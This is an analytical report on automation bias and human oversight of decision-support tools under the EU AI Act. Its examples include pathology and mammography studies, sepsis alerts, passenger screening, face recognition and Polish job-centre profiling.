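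Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI model's estimate shown. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The study used a real model, which was accurate on only about half of the images, partly because some came from datasets unlike its training data.

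The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's estimate without AI was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong estimate from the model. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
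| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Reliance on the advice (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average and seemed to soften the effect of the countdown. The countdown caused a statistically significant increase in the experts' reliance on the advice, but it did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgments more often. The errors in the overturned cases were larger under the countdown, but the eight-point gap could easily be chance, because there were only 19 such cases in each group and the errors varied by nearly 20 points from case to case.

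The reliance score measures how far an expert moved from their own estimate towards the model's. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, correctly below the threshold, and the model wrongly gives 40%. Moving halfway, a score of 0.5, would put the pathologist at 30%, on the wrong side. A score of 0.55, the experts' average under the countdown, would put them at 31% and lead to the same wrong decision. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same experiment, that giving well-intentioned, independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. A sensible habit can therefore produce a wrong decision when the first estimate is close to the threshold.

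The 7% is also too low as a measure of how easily wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 estimates include many where the model was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. The figure would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert was right alone and the model was wrong. However, some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the model, since people can judge the same slide differently two weeks later.

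The experts crossed the threshold to agree with the model 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Although the tool reduced the average error, it introduced slightly more mistakes at the threshold than it corrected. A provider that reported only the average would give a hospital too favourable a picture.

In the 2026 analysis, the model's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under the countdown. Experts relied on it less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite two conflicting studies on time pressure. People who were short of time relied more on automation in one study and less in the other.

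The ten-second limit differs from the time pressure pathologists mostly face, which the researchers acknowledge comes from the number of samples. A pathologist with a long queue can still spend five minutes on a puzzling slide and catch up on easy ones, which the countdown did not allow. But the experiment also left out the fatigue that comes after hours of such work.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

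*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a 2021 paper by Jacobs and colleagues that the EDPS cites, tested whether explanations help. The experiment varied the form of explanation that accompanied a machine's antidepressant recommendations to 220 clinicians, and scored the clinicians' choices against the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, clinicians did significantly worse than when they chose alone. By contrast, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that such measures helped readers of 200 mammogram images, but the study had only four readers. An explanation that a doctor can check against the image may well work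 differently from one that merely sounds plausible. Providers cannot assume that adding an explanation will satisfy point (b) as well as point (c), on interpreting the output correctly.

### A trial in which AI advice helped

Studies that deliberately give wrong advice show how people respond to a tool's mistakes, but not whether patients are better off with the tool. The Swedish MASAI trial examined whether patients benefit from AI in breast screening, and included more than 105,000 women. In one group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the screen. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

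Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The rate of false positives was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Sending most images to a single reader could have caused more cancers to be missed. But in follow-up results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

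The trial did not measure automation bias. Some radiologists may have accepted wrong output, but any harm from this was smaller than the benefit. The reduction in workload also matters for oversight, because a hospital could either give its radiologists more time for the difficult images or cut staff.

### Sepsis alerts on the ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, are common in hospital patients. Early-warning software monitors the electronic records of everyone on the ward and alerts staff when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. Clinicians usually have longer to respond than an emergency dispatcher, but they have to weigh an alert about one patient against the needs of their other patients.

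Two American systems show how much such tools differ. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Two 2022 papers in *Nature Medicine*, one by Henry and colleagues and one by Adams and colleagues, studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, in five hospitals.

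| | Epic's model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Alerts | Flagged 18% of all hospital stays; about 12% of those involved sepsis | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those |
| Benefit | In only 7% of all sepsis cases did the model flag a patient whom staff had not treated in time | Antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |
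| Deaths | Not studied | 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies defined and timed sepsis differently. Still, a clinician on the Michigan wards would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would have missed two-thirds of the cases. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the model. Epic's published figures had been considerably better, which suggests that a hospital cannot meet Article 14(4)(a), on understanding a system's limits, by relying on the provider's numbers alone. Many hospitals lack researchers like Michigan's who can check a model on the hospital's own patients.

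Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS sepsis alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one. This is consistent with staff learning when a tool deserves attention, and it suggests that training should include practice with real alerts.

Prompt confirmation of alerts may not explain the lower death rate. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts nobody confirmed in that time. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, but the groups may have differed in other ways. A ward that confirms alerts promptly probably has more staff and may give better care generally. The software's lead developer had also founded a company to sell it.

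A later study at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), measured how often Epic's model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. It did so 87% of the time counting predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% counting only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% counting only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from signs that clinicians were already worried. A doctor who orders a blood test and then sees a high score may take it as independent confirmation, when it partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

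The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a tool that uses fixed rules and so probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial covering about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The electronic record alerted staff when a patient met at least two of three criteria: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. After adjustment, patients on wards with the alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Clinicians can overlook or over-trust these alerts as easily as those from an AI system, but a nurse can check the criteria at the bedside in under a minute.

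### The case against a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the awareness Article 14(4)(b) calls for can do much about these problems. People who are aware of a bias may still not resist it, and psychologists have not settled what causes the bias in work with AI or what reduces it. The experiments above establish the bias, but none compared doctors who had received a warning with doctors who had not, so they do not show whether the remedy lawmakers chose works.

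The awareness requirement would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to infer awareness from behaviour. One wrong decision is weak evidence of bias. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists misgraded about a fifth of the images even when the AI's suggestion was right, so a misgraded image after a wrong suggestion could be an ordinary mistake. Establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, and re-creating a hospital's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most realistic kind of proof. An expert could, for instance, examine what the provider told overseers about the bias, or look for decisions made suspiciously fast.

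Their other objection, that often nobody knows what the right decision would have been, is weaker in medicine than in hiring or the courts. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious mass was cancer, and Rosbach and colleagues could compare each estimate with detailed annotations of the cells. But they could identify overturned judgments only because they had recorded each expert's estimate before showing them the advice. Most hospitals have no such record. If the software saved the doctor's first reading, an inspector could count reversals over several months, though this would not prove what happened in a particular case.

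Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may also lead people to discount good advice. They add that the Act singles out over-reliance and leaves out other biases, such as the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it outperforms people. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human error to machine control. In sepsis care, a clinician trained mainly to be sceptical might dismiss an alert that would have led to earlier antibiotics.

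### What design and training can do

The best reply starts from Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves rely on the word "effectively" to reject the view that a provider only has to inform overseers about automation bias. They argue that a provider has not met the requirement if the notice changes nothing. On their reading, if awareness proves insufficient, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures based on current research. They also think the deployer's duty to supply competent, trained and supported overseers includes awareness of the bias, so a hospital could not leave the matter entirely to the software company.

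Providers have considerable influence over how doctors use advice because they control what appears on the screen and when. Laux and Ruschemeier point to proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, which include reminding decision-makers of their own fallibility, slowing the pace, simplifying tasks and keeping a record of past decisions. Pathology software could similarly ask for the user's estimate before displaying its own. It could also warn the user when a slide looks unlike the images in its training data, which would have been useful in the pathology experiment. Providers can also improve the model so that doctors see less wrong advice.

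Training could also help, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better in both the mammography and the pathology experiments, but a short course cannot replace years of practice. The examples shown in training probably matter too. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment taught the radiologists that the product was reliable, and a vendor's demonstration may do the same. A better introduction would include cases where the software fails and let doctors discover the errors. The standards would need to specify whether tests for automation bias should also count as proof of compliance.

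This reply is more persuasive about design than about time. Changing the screen does not give a radiologist more minutes per image, and a prompt that slows each decision lengthens the queue. The hospital is responsible for staffing, and it could argue from the Act's wording on support that workload is its own decision. A regulator that accepted Laux and Ruschemeier's reading could still object to a plainly unmanageable caseload, but one that followed the literal wording of point (b) might accept a paragraph in the user manual as enough.

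### How medical devices come under the Act

Software that supports diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device under EU law. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) applies to most of it, and a separate regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. Under the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. That assessment triggers Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are therefore automatically high-risk, and that only a narrow group of devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, could avoid that classification.

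An AI mammography aid or sepsis alert would normally fall under Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2028, unless the rule on older systems exempts it.

During the negotiations on the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covers aviation. Health Action International, a campaign group, objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations, because the safeguards would depend on later legislation with no guaranteed date or content. The final compromise in May 2026 moved machinery out of Section A but left devices there. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, said this was not the outcome it had sought. For devices, the compromise only gave the Commission the power to limit requirements that overlap with product law.

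The question is still open because the Commission proposed a separate reform of the device rules on 16 December 2025. An evaluation had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the existing rules, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. Taylor Wessing says the proposal would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

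The EU has not adopted this reform. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's health committee approved its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee supports removing AI requirements that duplicate the device rules, and wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI-based devices. The full Parliament is due to vote at its session of 14 to 17 December, and can then begin negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states.

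An expert named Gilbert says in Medical Device Network that medical devices "completely" need the human oversight requirements of Article 14, and that these should not be left unresolved. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from assessing devices, but the concern is reasonable.

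If medical devices came under the same limited regime as aviation, hospitals could be affected more than manufacturers. The device rules already require manufacturers to demonstrate safety and performance. Article 26 would require hospitals to give their overseers competence, authority and support, but under the limited regime it would no longer apply directly to devices. The health committee seems to have noticed this gap, since it also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Those rules could specify how many scans or alerts one clinician may reasonably handle, which neither the AI Act nor the committee's reported position does.

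## Passenger screening and face recognition

Article 14 mostly lets software companies and hospitals decide how a doctor should check an AI system's advice, but EU law is more specific about two tools that flag people for the police or border authorities. When software links an airline passenger to a police record or a suspicious travel pattern, an official must review the match before any other authority receives it. When a camera system identifies someone by their face, two people must normally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive the second confirmation for police and border work.

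### From booking to border check

Airlines keep a record of every booking, which typically includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, method of payment and luggage. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, they send these records to a national office, the passenger information unit. The unit may use them only against terrorism and serious crime. According to the European Commission's review of the directive's first years (2020), the records arrive 48 to 24 hours before the scheduled departure.

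Under Article 6 of the directive, the unit's software then compares the records with police databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with criteria that officials have set in advance. The Commission's examples of such criteria are a booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

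A member of the unit's staff must then review every match individually, "by non-automated means", to verify whether another authority needs to act. For example, the passenger may only have the same name as a wanted person. If the match passes this review, the unit sends it to the police or customs, who decide whether to arrest, question, search or discreetly observe the passenger.

The software is therefore a decision-support tool, and the reviewer in effect oversees it. The AI Act probably does not cover most of this screening, because comparing names with a list and applying rules that officials wrote is not inference as the Act uses the term. The duty to review comes from the directive and from the Court of Justice's interpretation of it.

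### The ruling in *Ligue des droits humains*

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive violated fundamental rights. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, the Court of Justice found that the directive seriously interferes with privacy because it subjects everyone who flies to continuous, untargeted surveillance, but upheld it on a narrow reading.

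Manual review is central to that reading. The Court noted that the software works with unverified data. It also noted that reviewers had found at least five in six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be wrongly matched. The system's suitability "essentially depends" on the review working properly. Human oversight has a smaller role in the AI Act, where it is one safeguard among several.

The Court therefore held that each unit needs objective criteria to help its staff judge whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated check was discriminatory. The unit must not pass a match on if the review produces no reasonable suspicion or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory. It must also document its reviews so that the data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can check them. If the reviewer's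 conclusion differs from the software's result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

These conditions go further than Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, which enables an overseer to disregard an output but does not specify when they should. The Court also held that the unit must have the material and human resources necessary for its review. The AI Act's closest equivalent is the "necessary support" in Article 26. The Court set no maximum caseload, but a government that left its unit badly understaffed would struggle to argue that the review worked properly.

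Passengers need not see the software's criteria or the reviewers' criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how both sets work so that they can decide whether to go to court. A court reviewing the decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind it.

### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

The directive allows the software to use only "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded that this rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the individual review may become pointless, and the passenger may lose any real chance of challenging the result in court.

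It is less clear whether the ruling covers a model that no longer learns. Suppose developers train a model on past smuggling cases, then freeze it, and officials approve its weights before use. The model cannot modify itself, so the Court's description does not strictly fit. But a reviewer who sees only that a passenger scored 0.87 still cannot check the reasons for the score, and the passenger cannot contest them. The Court's reasons therefore apply almost as strongly to an opaque frozen model as to one that keeps learning. A simple model whose few weights a reviewer could read would be easier to defend.

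On passenger records, the Court is stricter than the AI Act. Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret an output correctly, but it lets providers sell systems that are hard to explain and then add interpretation tools. The Court treated an understandable reason for a match as a condition of meaningful review.

The Court also restricted the criteria. Officials may not use a person's race, religion, political opinions or health, or a neutral-looking criterion that puts people with such characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must also include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour. For example, paying cash for a last-minute ticket might count against someone, while years of regular trips to the same city might help them. Units must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce wrong matches.

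In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board was still advising units on how to adapt to it, in *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*.

### How many matches survive review

The Commission's review gives EU-wide figures for 2018 and 2019. The German government gives more recent figures in two replies to questions from members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

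| | EU, 2018 | EU, 2019 | Germany, 2024 | Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software, as a share of passengers | 0.25% | 0.59% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Passed on after review, as a share of passengers | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Share of flagged matches that reviewers rejected | 84% | 81% | 58% | 59% |

In 2019, the software flagged 590 of every 100,000 passengers, and reviewers forwarded 110 of them. Reviewers therefore rejected 81%, slightly below the Court's "at least five out of six", which fits the 2018 figures better. The German percentages are based on cases and include frequent flyers more than once, so they are only roughly comparable with the EU's.

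Reviewers sometimes reject a match even though the software found the right person. The Commission reports that some countries tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the directive's scope. The lower German rejection rate could mean that the matching has improved or that the reviewers are less strict, and the figures do not show which.

The 59% rejection rate is better evidence of a working review than the housing official's rare overrides, because it shows that reviewers were not simply approving every match. But many of the rejections may have been easy, such as when a passenger had a wanted person's name but a different date of birth. Automation bias would matter more in doubtful cases, and the figures do not distinguish these from the easy ones.

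Reviewers in Germany also seem to have a reasonable amount of time. In 2025 the unit reviewed all 247,042 cases the software generated. In June 2026 it had 100 posts, all filled. If 100 people each worked 220 days of 450 minutes and only reviewed matches, they would have 40 minutes per case. The true figure must be lower, because the unit also handled 7,120 requests to search stored records and has other duties. If reviews took half the staff's time, each case would get 20 minutes, as much as the housing official would need for a doubtful file.

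Nobody knows how often the reviewers were right. They passed on 100,406 cases in 2025. From these, police and customs recorded 12,819 measures in which they found the passenger and confirmed that this was the person sought, 1,556 of them based on arrest notices. But 76,204 of the cases concerned objects on a wanted list, presumably mostly stolen or lost passports, and the government has not evaluated the results. It also gives no estimate of how many real suspects the reviewers rejected.

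Criteria produced 4,615 of the German matches in 2025, less than 2% of the total. The rest came from comparisons with databases. In October 2025 the unit was using 83 sets of criteria, which it calls patterns. The Court's limits on self-learning systems therefore affect a small part of the German reviewers' work, though it is the part that singles out people the police are not already looking for. The government does not publish a separate rejection rate for patterns, which would show how well they work.

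### The deadline in ETIAS

Under the PNR Directive, the reviewer in practice has to finish before the aircraft lands if the police are to meet a passenger at the gate. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will have an explicit deadline. Visitors who do not need a visa will have to apply for permission to travel, software will check each application, and a person will have to review any it flags.

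Afar's *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement* (2026) reports, citing the official ETIAS website, that most applicants will have an answer within minutes, but some will wait up to four days. The limit rises to 14 days if the authorities ask for more documents, and to 30 days if they request an interview.

Four days is far longer than the few seconds a dispatcher has, but it does not guarantee that a reviewer will spend long on any application. If a national office receives 500 flagged applications a day and its staff can properly examine 300, the backlog reaches 1,200 after six days, which is four days' work. From then on the staff must hurry or request unnecessary documents to gain time. Strict deadlines protect applicants from delay, but they protect the quality of the review only if the office has enough staff.

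ETIAS is not yet running. On 14 October, Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that it had no confirmed launch date and that the application portal was closed. The delay is due to problems with the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new digital border register, on which ETIAS depends. In August, Donmez (2026) cited a report in *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* that a launch in 2027 looked more likely than one in 2026. If ETIAS starts before 2 August 2027, any AI components in it will have until the end of 2030 to comply with the AI Act.

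### Two people for every face match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually without their taking part and by comparing their faces with a database. It does not include passport gates, which only check that a traveller is the person shown in the passport. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

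Under Recital 73, the two verifications should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to record them automatically in its logs. The two people may belong to different organisations. Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who verified the results.

A deployer could thus comply, at least on paper, with two clicks under two names. The log would not record what either person looked at, but it could still help an inspector. If one confirmation regularly followed the other within a second or so, the second person could hardly have compared the faces.

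The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The Act does not define "disproportionate", and the paragraph does not require an assessment of each case, so a parliament could apparently exempt all police use at once.

The practical argument for the exception is that a wanted person spotted by a camera in a crowded station may be gone before a colleague has confirmed the match. This applies to live cameras, but much less to an investigator who searches a database for a face from last week's footage. The exception also covers the uses in which a wrong match can lead to detention or deportation. A stadium that was legally allowed to use face recognition to keep out banned fans would need two people to confirm a match, while the police outside might need only one.

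Other rules would still apply to the police. Even without the two-person check, Article 14 requires that at least one person be able to understand and override the system. Article 5 prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims. It also prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. These rules already apply, while Article 14(5) takes effect with the other high-risk rules.

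### How officers treated live alerts in Britain

The most useful recent field figures come from Britain, where the AI Act does not apply and police routinely use live facial recognition. Software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone it flags. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in London from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025.

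Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers arrested none of the ten people falsely flagged in that period. They did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six.

Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and the report does not explain why officers left four people alone. They may have seen that the faces differed, or lost sight of the person. Still, officers approached more than half of the wrongly flagged people and discovered the mistake only by talking to them. The stop itself served as the check, which prevented wrongful arrests but made innocent people account for themselves to the police.

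London officers have good reason to trust the software. If each arrest followed a correct alert, no more than about 1% of alerts were wrong, compared with 81% of the matches that PNR reviewers handled in 2019. Those reviewers learn from daily experience that most matches are false, but an officer in London could work for months without seeing a false alert, which is how learned carelessness develops.

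According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson in central London and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the police policy in court. The High Court upheld the policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The claim concerned the policy's lawfulness, so the result does not show that the officers handled the alert well.

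The police usually publish false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives a rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces scanned in London. This rate is of little use to an officer judging whether an alert is correct. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The rate is again 0.0003%, even though every alert was wrong.

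The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. Officers there should expect most alerts to be correct, while officers at a quiet station should expect most to be wrong. An overseer would need to know the local share of correct alerts to interpret the output correctly, as Article 14(4)(c) requires.

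Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police wrote in its annual report, quoted by the BBC, that the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what proportion of the people scanned were Black. If half were, the chance of getting at least eight out of ten would be about 5%. If three in ten were, it would be about 0.2%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Officers who trust the software equally for everyone would carry any such bias into their stops.

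### Whether a second check helps

The British figures do not separate alerts that one officer checked from alerts that two officers checked, so they cannot show whether the rule in Article 14(5) works.

Suppose one person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 95% of true ones. If a second person judges equally well and independently, both will confirm 4% of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2) and about 90% of the true ones (0.95 × 0.95). The second check removes four-fifths of the false matches the first person confirmed, but also rejects a few more true ones. If the second person always agrees with the first, the figures stay at 20% and 95%.

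Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between, depending on the cause of the mistake. A second person is a good safeguard against one-off lapses, because two operators are unlikely to be tired or distracted at the same moment. It is a poor safeguard when the evidence is misleading. Thompson's face resembled his brother's, and a second officer looking at the same two pictures would probably have made the same mistake.

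Both people also know that the software has declared a match, so each may look mainly for similarities. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests that each person should make their own comparison, but it does not expressly bar the second person from seeing the software's score or the first person's answer. Each may also be less careful because they can assume that the other will notice an error.

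A deployer can make the two checks more independent. The second person could judge the match before seeing the first person's answer. For recorded footage, they could look at several similar faces, including the one from the watchlist, and say which, if any, is the person in the footage. They could also check something other than the face, such as an identity document or a tattoo. In a live deployment there may be no time for a set of photographs, but an officer can still ask for a name. The draft European standard on human oversight has clauses on independent reviewers, which could make the requirement to verify "separately" more specific.

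### What written criteria add

The two models protect people in different ways.

| | Passenger records | Remote face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | An official in the passenger information unit, before the police or customs decide | At least two people, unless the law exempts the use |
| Time available | Usually a day or more | Seconds for a live alert, longer for recorded footage |
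| What they must establish | Reasonable suspicion, and no sign of discrimination, under written criteria | That the identification is correct |
| What the record shows | How the unit reviewed the match | Who verified the match |

With written criteria, a reviewer who checks a passenger's record against them and finds nothing suspicious has to drop the match, even if the software rated it as very likely. Two people who are only asked to "confirm" a match may each apply a different threshold. Written criteria also let a supervisor check a sample of old cases to see whether the reviewer applied them properly. If the log contains only two names, the supervisor has to judge each match from scratch.

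Using criteria does not require hiring a second reviewer, which helps an office with a long queue. But a reviewer can apply them mechanically, without thinking about the passenger. If the criteria are wrong, every reviewer in the unit will make the same mistake, just as two officers might both misjudge the same photograph. The Court asked for uniform practice within each unit, not across the EU, so two countries could treat the same match differently.

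Rules are also harder to write for faces. Officials can specify which travel patterns justify suspicion, but no rule can state exactly when two photographs show the same person. A police force could still write rules about the evidence around a match. It could set a minimum image quality, require officers to check a document before detaining anyone, and warn them that a close relative of a wanted person may trigger an alert. That warning might have helped Thompson more than a second officer would have.

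Written criteria and a check by a second person work best together, because the criteria settle how much evidence is enough and the second person can catch lapses in applying them. A government that uses the exception in Article 14(5) because two people would be too slow could still require written criteria, which officers can learn before a deployment and apply quickly on the street. Article 14(5) does not require it to replace the second person with another safeguard.

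## Job-centre profiling and police risk scores under heavy caseloads

Reviewers in Germany's passenger information unit rejected 59% of the software's matches in 2025. Advisers in Polish job centres, who also had the final say, changed their profiling software's result in fewer than 1% of cases. Spanish police have kept about 95% of the results from a tool that estimates how much danger a victim of partner violence is in. The Polish advisers and Spanish police usually have minutes or hours for a case, but they also have many other cases waiting.

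### Three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the profile was based on 24 questions. The software answered eight of them, including age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. An adviser asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the closest answers from fixed lists. Each answer carried points, and the total determined the profile.

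| Profile | Supposed job prospects | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Best | 2–5% | Job placement, and some extras such as a subsidy to start a business |
| II | Middling | About two-thirds | The widest range, including training and subsidised work |
| III | Worst | About 30% | A few special programmes, which job centres rarely ran |

The shares come from *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. People in the third profile, many of them ill, disabled or addicted, lost access to most of the help on offer.

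Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on the unemployed were unreliable and that the ministry had fitted the profiling formula to assumptions made in advance. An internal ministry report gave the intended split as about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The ministry later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. Whether someone was put in the third profile therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted there, and an adviser could not have discovered this from an interview.

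### Five minutes per interview

Advisers could replace the assigned profile with another, but they had to justify the change in writing. The software also reminded them that it recorded every change, so the ministry could check them. About half of the advisers (49.3%) changed at least one profile, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Other research found a higher share, though still below 4%.

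Workload probably explains much of this. In 2014 each adviser had an average of 234 unemployed people to handle, and the reform added the profiling interviews without adding staff. One short-staffed office estimated about seven minutes per interview, close to the imaginary housing official's 7.5 minutes. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If an adviser needed three minutes to write a justification, changing a profile would have made an average interview more than 50% longer.

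According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and advisers lacked sufficient training and clear guidelines on when to depart from the result. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared repercussions if somebody later questioned their decision. In many offices the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on individuals' cognitive limits and neglected such differences in policy and organisation.

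The advisers' agreement with the software is unlikely to mean that it was nearly always right, because in a government evaluation 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

### Influence before the score

The override figures also don't capture some of the advisers' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that advisers shaped the result by how they asked questions and recorded answers. One question, about why the person had difficulty taking up work, offered 22 possible reasons, but not homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, some advisers ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions", and some made sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

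The unemployed could not correct any of this. The ministry told advisers to conceal the answer options because it feared people would give false answers to get help. Some interviewees did not know they had a profile, and there was no procedure for appealing against the profile itself.

Advisers interpreted the answers that produced the outcome, and an adviser who disagreed could tick a different box without having to justify it. An inspector who had only the log would therefore have misread the 0.58% as evidence that advisers rarely disagreed and had almost no effect on the outcome.

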